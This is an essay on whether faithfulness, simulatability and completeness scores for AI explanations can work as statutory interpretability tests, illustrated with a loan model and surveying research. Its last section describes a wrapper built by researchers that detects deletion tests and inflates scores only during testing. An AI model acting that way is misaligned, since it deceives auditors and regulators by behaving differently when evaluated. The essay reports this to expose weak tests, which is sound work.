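# Faithfulness, simulatability and completeness scores as legal tests of AI interpretability

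## What the scores measure and what a legal test needs

Researchers compute interpretability scores to judge how well an explanation describes an AI model. An explanation is any account of why the model gave an output, such as marked input features, a reason written in words, or a map of the model's internal parts. Researchers built the scores mainly to compare explanation methods. A law could in principle set a minimum score that a model's explanations must reach, but it would then depend on properties of the scores that aren't needed for comparing methods.

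Suppose a statute required any model that decides on loans to be interpretable, and an inspector went to a bank to check. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) defines interpretability as how easily a person can understand the way a model reaches its decisions. The inspector can't measure that directly, but can run the model, change its inputs, show its explanations to people and, if the bank allows it, examine and alter the model's internals. The scores come from operations like these.

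### What there is to measure

A loan model takes an application as its input. The application consists of features such as income, existing debt, missed payments, years in the present job and postcode. The output is "approve" or "refuse". Many models also attach a confidence score to the output, usually a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the calculation points that way. (A confidence of 0.82 in a refusal need not mean an 82% chance that the applicant would default.)

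A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. For a refused credit application, the numbers might be 0.40 for missed payments, 0.25 for debt and 0.01 for postcode. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, produce these numbers by running the model on altered versions of the application and recording how the output changes.

If the model is a neural network, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. Its internal parts are the units that compute these activations and the connections that carry them forward. Ablation cancels an activation's contribution by replacing the activation with zero, an average, or its value from another input. If ablating a part turns the refusal into an approval, that part mattered to the refusal.

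### Three families of score

In a hypothetical example, a bank's model refuses an applicant with confidence 0.82, and the bank attributes the refusal to missed payments and existing debt.

A deletion test removes the features named in the explanation, or keeps only those features, and records how the output changes. The inspector replaces the missed payments and the debt with neutral values and runs the model again. Its confidence in refusal falls from 0.82 to 0.35. This drop of 0.47 is the explanation's comprehensiveness score, and a higher score is better. She then keeps those two features and neutralises the rest. Confidence falls only to 0.78. This drop of 0.04 is the sufficiency score, and a lower score is better.

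Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Suppose an inspector gives loan officers a stack of applications and asks them to guess what the model decided, first without explanations and then with them. If they get 60 out of 100 right without explanations and 75 with them, the explanations added 15 correct guesses. Whoever makes the guesses is called the simulator, and a language model can do this instead of the officers.

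Calculating circuit scores requires access to the network's internal parts. A circuit is a subset of those parts and their connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour, in this case turning missed payments and debt into a refusal. The inspector disables everything outside the circuit and checks that the model still refuses. Circuit completeness also requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after she disables the same parts in both. If she disables the part that reads missed payments, and the circuit then approves the applicant while the full model still refuses, the full model has another route to refusal, perhaps through the postcode, that the circuit leaves out.

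### Faithful and plausible explanations

Lenders do care about missed payments, so the bank's explanation sounds sensible, but that is no evidence that the model used them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. A system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will tend to produce plausible text, but nothing guarantees that the text is faithful.

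The main danger for legal purposes is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, because a garbled one would at least put a judge on guard. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

An inspector cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Anyone who could tell that way whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people perform when given an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, though the highlights have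 nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The same warning applies to simulatability, because an explanation can help people guess an output without describing what produced it.

The quality of one explanation is also different from the interpretability of a model, so an inspector who measures explanations is not directly testing whether the model is "interpretable", as a statute may require. Each deletion figure above belongs to one explanation of one refusal. The same model could have a faithful explanation for this applicant and a misleading one for the next, and a model that nobody can follow as a whole may still allow accurate explanations of some single decisions. Some researchers prefer to avoid the problem by using models that are simple enough to read, such as short decision trees. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that aim but treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that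 needs testing like any other. They point to attention weights, internal numbers that many researchers had read as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that reading.

### Four demands on a legal test

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a shorthand from the social sciences in which validity means "is it right?" and reliability means "can it be repeated?" A legal test needs both. It must also give consistent results across laboratories and resist manipulation by a firm with a stake in the result.

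A score is valid if it measures what the legal test is about. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that an institution must show validity for the particular claim and use at issue. Their example is a hiring model that accurately forecasts how long employees will stay. Its accuracy is no evidence that an applicant with a low forecast lacks diligence. A deletion score can be overread in the same way. It shows that the output changed when certain features were removed, but a further argument is needed to conclude that the applicant received the real reasons. Mukundan and colleagues contrast the hiring model with software that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. That disease has visible signs, and researchers could compare the software's verdicts with those of ophthalmologists. Nobody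 has a comparable set of correct answers for explanations of a complicated model, so validity is the hardest of the four demands to meet.

Without an answer key, different scores can all be offered as measures of faithfulness and still disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which checks how well an attribution predicts the size of changes in the output. For any two of the three, they found cases where the measures rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. In the loan example, suppose the missed payments alone would lead to a refusal, and so would the debt alone. An explanation that lists only the missed payments gets a perfect sufficiency score, because they are enough for a refusal. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the debt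 still produces a refusal when the missed payments are removed. Shanklin and colleagues do not regard either measure as broken. "Faithful" can mean that the decision depended on a feature or that the feature was enough for it, and someone has to choose between these meanings. In a statute, that choice would be a legal one, even if it looked like a technical detail.

A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated. Jacobs and Wallach cite an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in which a New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the model was probably measuring something else. Explanation scores can also vary, because some attribution methods draw random samples and can return a somewhat different list each time.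 Agreement between repeat runs is called repeatability, which NIST (1994), the US standards institute, defines as closeness between successive results obtained with the same procedure, observer and instrument, in the same place, within a short time.

A firm and a regulator will rarely share those conditions, so reproducibility matters too. NIST defines it as agreement under changed conditions and says that a valid statement of it must specify what changed. ASTM, a standards body that publishes test methods for materials and products, defines it as how far results vary when different laboratories apply the same test method to samples from the same batch. Computing has used the term less consistently. The ACM, the main society of computer scientists, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, and its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* now uses "reproduced" when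 a different team gets the result with the same experimental setup. The ASTM sense is the useful one for a legal test. Two independent laboratories with the same model, explanations and written instructions should get nearly the same number. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), by Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, makes a related point about the draft of the EU's AI Act. It argues that relying on a metric replaces one uncertainty with another if the results depend on subjective judgement and cannot be reproduced, or if trade secrecy hides how the metric works.

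### When the firm controls the model and the explanation

Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. The risk of gaming is greater here than in many other kinds of testing because the bank both builds the model and picks the method that explains it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own system, from adversarial ones, such as a customer contesting a refusal. In an adversarial setting, the bank has an incentive to prefer the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

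It also has many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same prediction for one person, made by a model trained on income data, and got markedly different attributions. On a diabetes dataset, two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions received different attributions even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. In a toy example with two population groups, changing the reference data (the cases against which SHAP compares an individual) from one group to the whole population moved almost all the importance from one feature to another. None of these choices involved tampering, and each was defensible on its own, so an examiner would have little to object to.

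Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance for discrimination between groups. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, but it helps less when a refused applicant is legally entitled to reasons, as under US credit law. She cannot learn what counted against her from a statistic about thousands of other applicants, so someone still has to check the reasons she is given.

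Two recent papers suggest ways to make that check harder to game. A deletion test that covers only the features a bank has listed will miss any it left out. According to *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), an auditor can remove the incentive to omit factors by reserving a small part of the checking for factors chosen independently of the report, without increasing the total amount of checking. Experiments with five language models were consistent with this, although the models followed the incentive reliably only when the researchers stated it explicitly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that deeper access to a model's internals makes manipulation easier to detect, since a developer would have to fake many layers of activations. To support both remedies, the law would have to specify more than a score and give auditors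 the right to choose what to test and to inspect the model's internals.

### From a ranking to a pass mark

Even a score that met all four demands would not include a cut-off. Research papers mostly report rankings, such as method A beating method B on a given model. A statutory threshold is a numeric pass mark set by a law or by a standard the law refers to, so it has to separate acceptable scores from unacceptable ones, even when they are as close as 0.60 and 0.59.

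*Normalized AOPC* (2024), by Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, shows that faithfulness scores can differ between models even when the explanations are equally correct. It uses two models that add up four yes-or-no features, which are simple enough that the correct attribution is known exactly. The first model gives the features weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The test removes the features one at a time, starting with the most important, and averages the total fall in output after each of the four steps. With perfectly correct explanations, the first model scores 0.75 and the second 0.90, only because the second relies on fewer features. A pass mark of 0.80 would therefore reject the first model's explanation even though it is correct.

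The same thing happens with real language models. On a set of short reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is near the ceiling for the first and poor for the second. When they rescaled the scores to each model's own limits, rankings of explanation methods within a single model mostly held up, but rankings across models often changed. A law that applies one number to every bank is comparing across models. Rescaling helps with that but leaves open how much faithfulness is enough. Jacovi and Goldberg, who want a graded scale because they think strict faithfulness is practically unattainable, ask the field to define when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores explanation tools against provisions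 of the Act, but cautions that its rankings do not guarantee compliance because the scores depend on context.

A score can therefore work well for research and still be unsuitable as a pass mark. A researcher who averages over a thousand inputs to find the better of two methods can tolerate some wrong explanations and an error that shifts both results equally. The refused applicant has only her own explanation, so a good average does not help her if that explanation is wrong. The bank needs to know that a failing score reflects a real shortfall rather than measurement error. ASTM requires each of its test methods to state its repeatability and reproducibility, partly so that users can compare results with specification limits. Suppose the pass mark is 0.60, the bank's laboratory reports 0.63 and the inspector's reports 0.57. Unless someone has already measured how much competent laboratories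 usually differ on that test, neither side can tell whether the explanations fell short or the difference is ordinary variation between laboratories.

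## Deletion tests of feature explanations

The two laboratories should check that they ran the same deletion test before they argue over scores of 0.63 and 0.57. Every deletion test ranks the input features by the importance the explanation gives them, removes the top ones (or keeps only those), runs the model again, and scores the change in output. Versions differ in how many features the tester removes, what replaces them, and which change in output counts as good. These differences can change a score by more than the 0.06 that separates the laboratories.

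### From marked words to a number

Most of the experiments use texts or images, so the example here is a film review. Suppose a model labels the review positive with confidence 0.7, and the explanation marks a few words as the reason. The model's confidence in "positive" falls to 0.4 when those words are removed and rises to 0.8 when only those words are kept.

Write x for the whole review, R for the marked words and s for the model's confidence in the label it first gave. Then:

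- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R) = 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone) = 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1

The tester keeps tracking the original label, so 0.4 is the confidence in "positive", even though the model would now label the text negative. The negative sufficiency score is good, since lower is better. The model is more confident in "positive" when it sees only the marked words than when it sees the whole review, perhaps because the rest contains some complaints. Some papers subtract in the opposite order and prefer a high sufficiency score, so a score of −0.1 means little unless the convention is stated.

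DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed both scores in this form, as part of a benchmark of seven text collections in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. A feature attribution gives every word a number, so the tester has to decide how many words count as "the top ones". DeYoung and colleagues avoid a single cut-off by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the results.

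The averaging also needs a precise rule. Suppose those five removals lower the confidence in the film review by 0.02, 0.08, 0.18, 0.30 and 0.42. The formula in *ERASER* also counts a step at which nothing has been removed, so it divides the total of 1.00 by six, giving a score of 0.167. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages over only the 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% levels, which gives the same model and explanation a score of 0.245.

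Researchers who work with images usually remove pixels in batches, most important first, and plot the model's confidence as they go. A good explanation makes this deletion curve fall fast. For the insertion curve, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the most important pixels first, so a good explanation makes the curve rise fast. Infidelity tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. In the table, k is the number of features removed or restored so far, φ is the list of attributions, and I is a change made to the input.

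| Score | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | average over k of s(x without the top k features) | lower |
| Insertion curve | average over k of s(blurred x with the top k features restored) | higher |
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | average over k of s(x) − s(x without the top k features) | higher |
| Infidelity | average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]² | lower |

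In the infidelity formula, φ·I is the fall in confidence that the attributions predict, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. If the marked words in the film review have attributions adding up to 0.5, the explanation predicts a fall of 0.5 when the tester deletes them. The actual fall is 0.3, so the squared error is 0.04. The tester repeats this for many changes and averages the squared errors.

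In their first results on the benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with gradients on film reviews. Gradients measure how steeply the output responds to a small change in each word. They scored better than attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 to 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 to 0.097), where lower is better. LIME beat both on both scores, but its choice of words matched the human markings least well of the three, so the explanations that scored as most faithful were also the least plausible.

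LIME's comprehensiveness score ranged from 0.006 on one text collection to 0.437 on another, with a separate model trained for each collection. With a pass mark of 0.2, LIME would have failed on some collections and passed on others. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that these metrics were the best possible, and they called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### Inputs with holes in them

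A review with a fifth of its words deleted is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's confidence falls on such a text, the deleted words may have mattered, or the model may behave erratically on broken text.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They used a network that correctly classified 76.68% of photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because the damaged photographs were unlike those it had been trained on. An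 ordinary deletion test, which doesn't retrain the network, would have wrongly indicated that the randomly chosen pixels contained nearly all the important information.

They also built an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carried any information, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those features were removed, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held steady until all 12 had been removed.

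The method used to remove a word also affects the result. Hase and colleagues compared five methods: cutting the word out, replacing it with a placeholder symbol, setting its internal representation to zero, hiding it from the model's attention mechanism, and averaging the output over plausible substitutes. They removed the same randomly chosen words with each method and measured the model's accuracy. On one collection of short texts, setting the representations to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than using the placeholder did. Two inspectors who both remove the marked words could therefore be giving the model quite different inputs.

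Hase and colleagues agree that there is a problem here but find the usual account of it incomplete. They argue that for one finished model, the cause of a fall in confidence is clear, because the tester replaced the words and the output changed, and that a model that handled such texts better would be a different model. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, which it may not do. For example, an explanation of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative might replace the word with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the model's response to it, and any importance score computed from that response, depends on things like the random numbers from which training started.

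This version of the argument is more worrying for a legal test. A bank could train the same model design on the same data from a different random starting point and get a different comprehensiveness score, even though nothing a regulator cares about had changed.

### Two repairs and what they cost

Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels in each, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images, and records its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the explanation method. By this standard, three common methods did no better than picking pixels at random, although they had seemed to work without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

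ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs to compare eight methods at five removal levels, three times each. That many runs was impractical on ImageNet, so the comparison used a dataset of much smaller images.

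A bank with a modest credit model could perhaps afford the computing. The larger problem is that ROAR tests a newly trained network, not the one that made the decision. Hooker and colleagues answer that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. That is a fair defence when ranking explanation methods, but it does not help a refused applicant, because ROAR scores a whole method and cannot score a single explanation. It can also miss duplicated information, since accuracy may not fall until the last copy is removed. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring explanations usually improves their ROAR score, though blurring cannot add information about the model.

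Hase and colleagues change the original training instead. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with most of its words removed at random and the same correct label. The finished model has then seen many texts with missing words, so the tester can score individual explanations of the same model that makes the decisions. The method doubles the size of each training batch and lowers accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six text collections. But accuracy on texts with missing words rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the choice of filler almost stopped mattering.

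Explanation scores changed a great deal, mostly for the worse, when models were trained on masked texts. On a collection of yes-or-no questions, the best explanations from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 for ordinary models and 0.32 for models trained this way. Hase and colleagues think the higher figure is misleading, because when a model hasn't been trained on texts with missing words, it is easier to find words whose removal drives its confidence to an extreme.

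Their tables also give a rare estimate of how uncertain these scores are. They trained ten models per collection from different random starting points and calculated 95% intervals that allow for both the choice of texts and the starting point. With their best search method, average comprehensiveness on a set of articles about medical trials was 0.56 for ordinary models, give or take 0.10. Masked training lowered it to 0.39, give or take 0.04. The interval also narrowed on the other four collections in the main results. The laboratories' conflicting scores of 0.57 and 0.63 would both fall inside the wider interval. That interval describes an average over ten models and hundreds of texts, whereas a score for one explanation of one decision isn't averaged over anything.

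Hase and colleagues say that their method is not guaranteed to remove the influence of the random starting point. It also has to happen during training, so an inspector can't apply it to a model already in use. A law that relied on it would therefore regulate how banks train their models as well as how they explain them.

### How far the scores agree

Nobody can look up the correct explanation of a complicated model, so Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a method from psychological testing. Psychologists can't observe intelligence directly, but they can check whether different examiners and different tests give consistent results. Tomsett and colleagues trained one image classifier and used four attribution methods to explain its decisions on 10,000 small pictures. As a control, they added an edge detector, which outlines shapes in the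 picture and ignores the classifier. They then scored all five with deletion tests.

The study first tested whether the explanation methods ranked in the same order on every picture, treating each picture as a rater. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every picture produces the same ranking and 0 when the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector.

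A score may be sound even when its alpha is low, because one method might be more faithful on pictures of frogs and another on pictures of trucks. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores varied with the kind of picture. Whether or not the score is sound, a method's good average is weak evidence that its next explanation will be faithful.

Deletion tests can rank the same explanation methods differently depending on which pixels are removed first. In one comparison, which replaced removed pixels with an average colour, the method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient came top when the most important pixels were removed first. It came last when the least important were removed first, and an edge detector, which uses no information about the classifier, was among the best, ahead of some real explanations. A different score, which removes pixels one at a time and correlates each change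 with the attribution, had correlations of only 0.00 to 0.34 with the test that removes the most important pixels first. Even two runs of that test that differed only in whether the filler was an average or a random colour had correlations of just 0.57 to 0.77.

Tomsett and colleagues stress that they studied one model on one task, and that their results show what can go wrong, not what always does. Shanklin and colleagues cite *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), by Barr and colleagues, as evidence of a similar conflict, in which an explanation can score as faithful on one metric and unfaithful on another.

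More recent work has shifted towards language models and mostly examined related questions. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two faithfulness metrics for written explanations. On a set of commonsense questions, the metrics gave opposite results in an average of 48% of cases across four models, ranging from 36% to 54%. In about two thirds of these conflicts, the explanation passed the first metric and failed the second, so a firm free to choose between them could pick the first to improve its chances of passing.

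Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested the stability of explanations that are themselves made by deletion. They removed each word of a text in turn, noted which removal lowered the model's confidence most, then made small edits to the text and repeated the process. The top word changed in 47% of cases for two older and smaller models, compared with 12.5% for four larger language models. The gap remained when they counted only cases in which the model's label stayed the same. More stable explanations would make a legal test easier to repeat, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

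### Testing the tests

If scores conflict, someone has to decide which one to trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), by Chan and colleagues, introduced a measure called diagnosticity, the probability that a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. Since true faithfulness is unknown, the study paired genuine explanations with random ones and assumed that the genuine ones were more faithful. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scored higher on diagnosticity than the other metrics in that study. This is the best evidence in their favour, and it is useful to a researcher who wants to weed out useless methods. But a legal pass mark would have to separate a barely acceptable explanation from one that just falls short, and telling genuine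 explanations from random ones does not show that a metric can do that.

Hedström and colleagues took another approach with MetaQuantus, which scores metrics against a set of conditions that any good metric should meet. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) reports that none of the ten metrics examined was perfect, and that the best was Pixel Flipping, a simple test that removes pixels in order of importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that the conditions are themselves assumptions, and that they differ from those of Tomsett and colleagues.

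They wanted to test the metrics on explanations known to be correct, so they used decision trees, which anyone can read. A decision tree reaches its output through a chain of yes-or-no checks, in this case on single pixels, and the chain shows exactly which pixels it used. They trained one tree on 50,000 pictures of simple shapes on a black background and another on similar pictures with textured backgrounds. They turned each chain of checks into an attribution, treated it as a perfect explanation, and ran four metrics on it. They expected a score of 0 for infidelity and 1 for the other three metrics.

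| Metric | Expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

The first two metrics correlate attributions with changes in output, and region perturbation is a form of AOPC. Although the explanations were perfect, no metric scored them as perfect. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

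Part of this result is weaker than it looks. Edin and colleagues' example with four yes-or-no features had already shown that the way a model works can limit a fully correct explanation to an AOPC score of 0.75, so 1 was never a fair target for region perturbation. The answer key is also partly a matter of choice, because the tree's chain of checks fixes which pixels it used but not how much weight each one deserved. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose to base the weights on a quantity used in building the tree, and nothing guarantees that this quantity matches how far the output moves when a pixel changes. A metric that compares attributions with those movements may therefore have been right to score the answer key as imperfect.

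The comparison between the two backgrounds is more informative, because faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 on the black background to 0.30 on the textured one even though the rule for making explanations stayed the same. A blacked-out pixel often looks like an ordinary part of a picture with a black background, but it leaves a hole in a textured one. A large drop is therefore consistent with the out-of-distribution problem, though the background may not account for all of it because the two trees were different models.

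### Three choices inside every score

Shanklin and colleagues offer a different diagnosis. They call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Differences in scale and ties don't count.

The proof that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity all disagree in this sense needs only four features, each on or off. With all four on, the model's output is 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The proof compares three explanations. The tester removes each explanation's two highest-ranked features to score comprehensiveness, and keeps only those two to score sufficiency.

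| Attributions | Top two features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 14 | 19 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 15 | 13 | 25.5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 19 | 14 | 28 |

Each explanation scores better on one test. The first predicts every single-feature change exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 do almost nothing by themselves, and keeping only those two leaves an output of 1. Better measurement could not remove this conflict, because the example defines the output for every combination it uses, so the numbers contain no noise and no input is out of distribution.

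To locate the source of such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in one general form, which has three parts:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. Comprehensiveness uses one, the input without the named features. AOPC uses a whole series, and infidelity uses a random sample of changes.
- The assessment says which response counts in the explanation's favour. Comprehensiveness rewards a fall in confidence, and sufficiency rewards confidence that stays high. Infidelity rewards a change of the predicted size.
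- The aggregation combines the results into one number. Most metrics take the average, but faithfulness correlation asks whether large predicted changes go with large observed ones.

The faithfulness of explanation e for input x is 𝒜[ℓ(ω; s)], where ω is a comparison, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation. This form covers only tests that leave the model fixed, so it excludes ROAR. Each of the eight metrics ranks every pair of explanations the same way when rewritten in this form.

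Shanklin and colleagues then distinguish three reasons why metrics might disagree. People might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness. They might share one idea but fill in its details differently. Or the metrics might measure the same well-defined quantity with different amounts of error. Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason best explains the conflicts. All eight metrics share a standard of accuracy, because they compare an explanation with the model's own outputs, but they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation means.

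Shanklin and colleagues argue that a list of marked words by itself leaves open whether the prediction depended on those words or whether they would have been enough to produce it. Which of the two is meant has to be determined from the explanation's purpose, and they apply this approach to the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants.

### Unreliable or underspecified

A legislator should wait for better metrics if Miró-Nicolau and colleagues are right, but waiting won't help if Shanklin and colleagues are right, because no future metric can determine what "faithful" meant in a statute.

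One argument for the second view is weaker than it seems. Shanklin and colleagues infer that the metrics define different quantities, instead of measuring one quantity with different errors, because their form reproduces each metric exactly. But any formula has no error if its own output counts as its target. The argument from the ambiguity of explanations is stronger because it doesn't rely on rewriting the metrics in this form, and the four-feature example supports it directly.

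The distinction between sufficiency and dependence also helps explain some results that looked like unreliability. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least important pixels first, they tested whether the remaining pixels were enough to support the output. Removing the most important pixels first tests whether the output depended on them. If these are different questions, opposite rankings don't necessarily mean the tests are unreliable.

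Other results can't be explained this way. Filling with the average colour and filling with random colour test the same thing, yet the choice between them changed the ranking of methods. Scores also depended on the random numbers from which training began, which no reading of "faithful" explains. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of filler may be a matter of meaning in some settings and of measurement in others, and they treat reliability as a separate question from theirs.

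Both diagnoses hold, for different parts of the disagreement, and the order of repair matters. A regulator would first have to define the claim being tested, for instance that the refusal depended on the listed factors. That claim rules out sufficiency as the main score, however reliable it might be. The regulator could then standardize the filler, the removal levels and the averaging rule, and have several laboratories run the test on the same model and on copies trained from different starting points. Without the first step, two competent laboratories could each follow their own instructions correctly and get highly repeatable results, but still disagree about which of two explanations was more faithful.

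## How deletion scores can be raised without better explanations

Even if a regulator fixed the filler, the removal levels and the averaging rule, a bank could still raise its score by changing how its model answers during the test. A deletion test runs the model on texts with words missing, and a program can learn to tell these from whole texts. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a system that does this and changes the model's confidence only when it detects a test. Goodhart's law is that a measure loses its value once people aim for it.

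### A model that recognises the test

The system is a wrapper, a second program around an ordinary text classifier. When the classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, the wrapper sorts each incoming text into one of five cases: a whole review, only the marked words from a positive review, only the marked words from a negative review, a positive review without its marked words, or a negative review without its marked words. A fragment arrives without the rest of the review, so the wrapper has to guess the original label to determine which label's confidence to change.

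Whole reviews go to the original classifier, and the wrapper passes on the answer unaltered. For marked words alone, it reports a confidence of 1 in the original label. For a review without its marked words, it reports 0. Applied to the film review used earlier, this gives:

| | Original model | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the whole review | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Confidence without the marked words | 0.4 | 0 |
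| Confidence on the marked words alone | 0.8 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Ordinary users submit whole reviews, so they get the same labels and confidence scores as before. Similarly, a car can be programmed to cut its emissions only when it detects an official test.

Hsia and colleagues reverse the subtraction in sufficiency, so that higher is better for both scores. In their convention, the confidence on the whole text cancels out when the two scores are added:

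comprehensiveness + sufficiency = [s(x) − s(x without R)] + [s(R alone) − s(x)] = s(R alone) − s(x without R)

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the sum can't exceed 1. In the example, the sum is 0.4 for the original model and 1 with the wrapper. The confidence on the whole text, c, limits only how the sum is divided, with at most c for comprehensiveness and at most 1 − c for sufficiency. If there are only two labels, such as "approve" and "refuse", the confidence in the chosen one is at least 0.5. A wrapper that never misreads a text can therefore always raise comprehensiveness to at least 0.5.

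### Random words pass a mark of 0.5

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five text collections from DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, with classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018. They marked 10% of the words in each text, using attention weights, LIME, random choice or integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. Each pairing of a classifier with a marking method needed its own wrapper. On film reviews, comprehensiveness changed as follows:

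| Marking method | Original model | With wrapper | At a pass mark of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | fails, then passes |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | fails, then passes |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | fails, then passes |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | fails, then passes |

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of how well it labels reviews, stayed at 92.4 out of 100. If a law had set the pass mark at 0.5, a bank could have marked words at random, without using its model, and passed with 0.65, while LIME without the wrapper would have failed with 0.38.

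The other collections show the same pattern. Across all 20 combinations of collection and marking method, no original model scored above 0.38 and no wrapped model scored below 0.59. A pass mark of 0.5 would have failed every original model in the study and passed every wrapped one.

The scores for random marking on film reviews are identical to those on a collection of yes-or-no questions, so one set may be a copying error. But a separate measurement on the film reviews shows a difference in the same direction. When Hsia and colleagues removed randomly marked words, the original model's average confidence was still 94.8%, and the wrapped model's was 3%.

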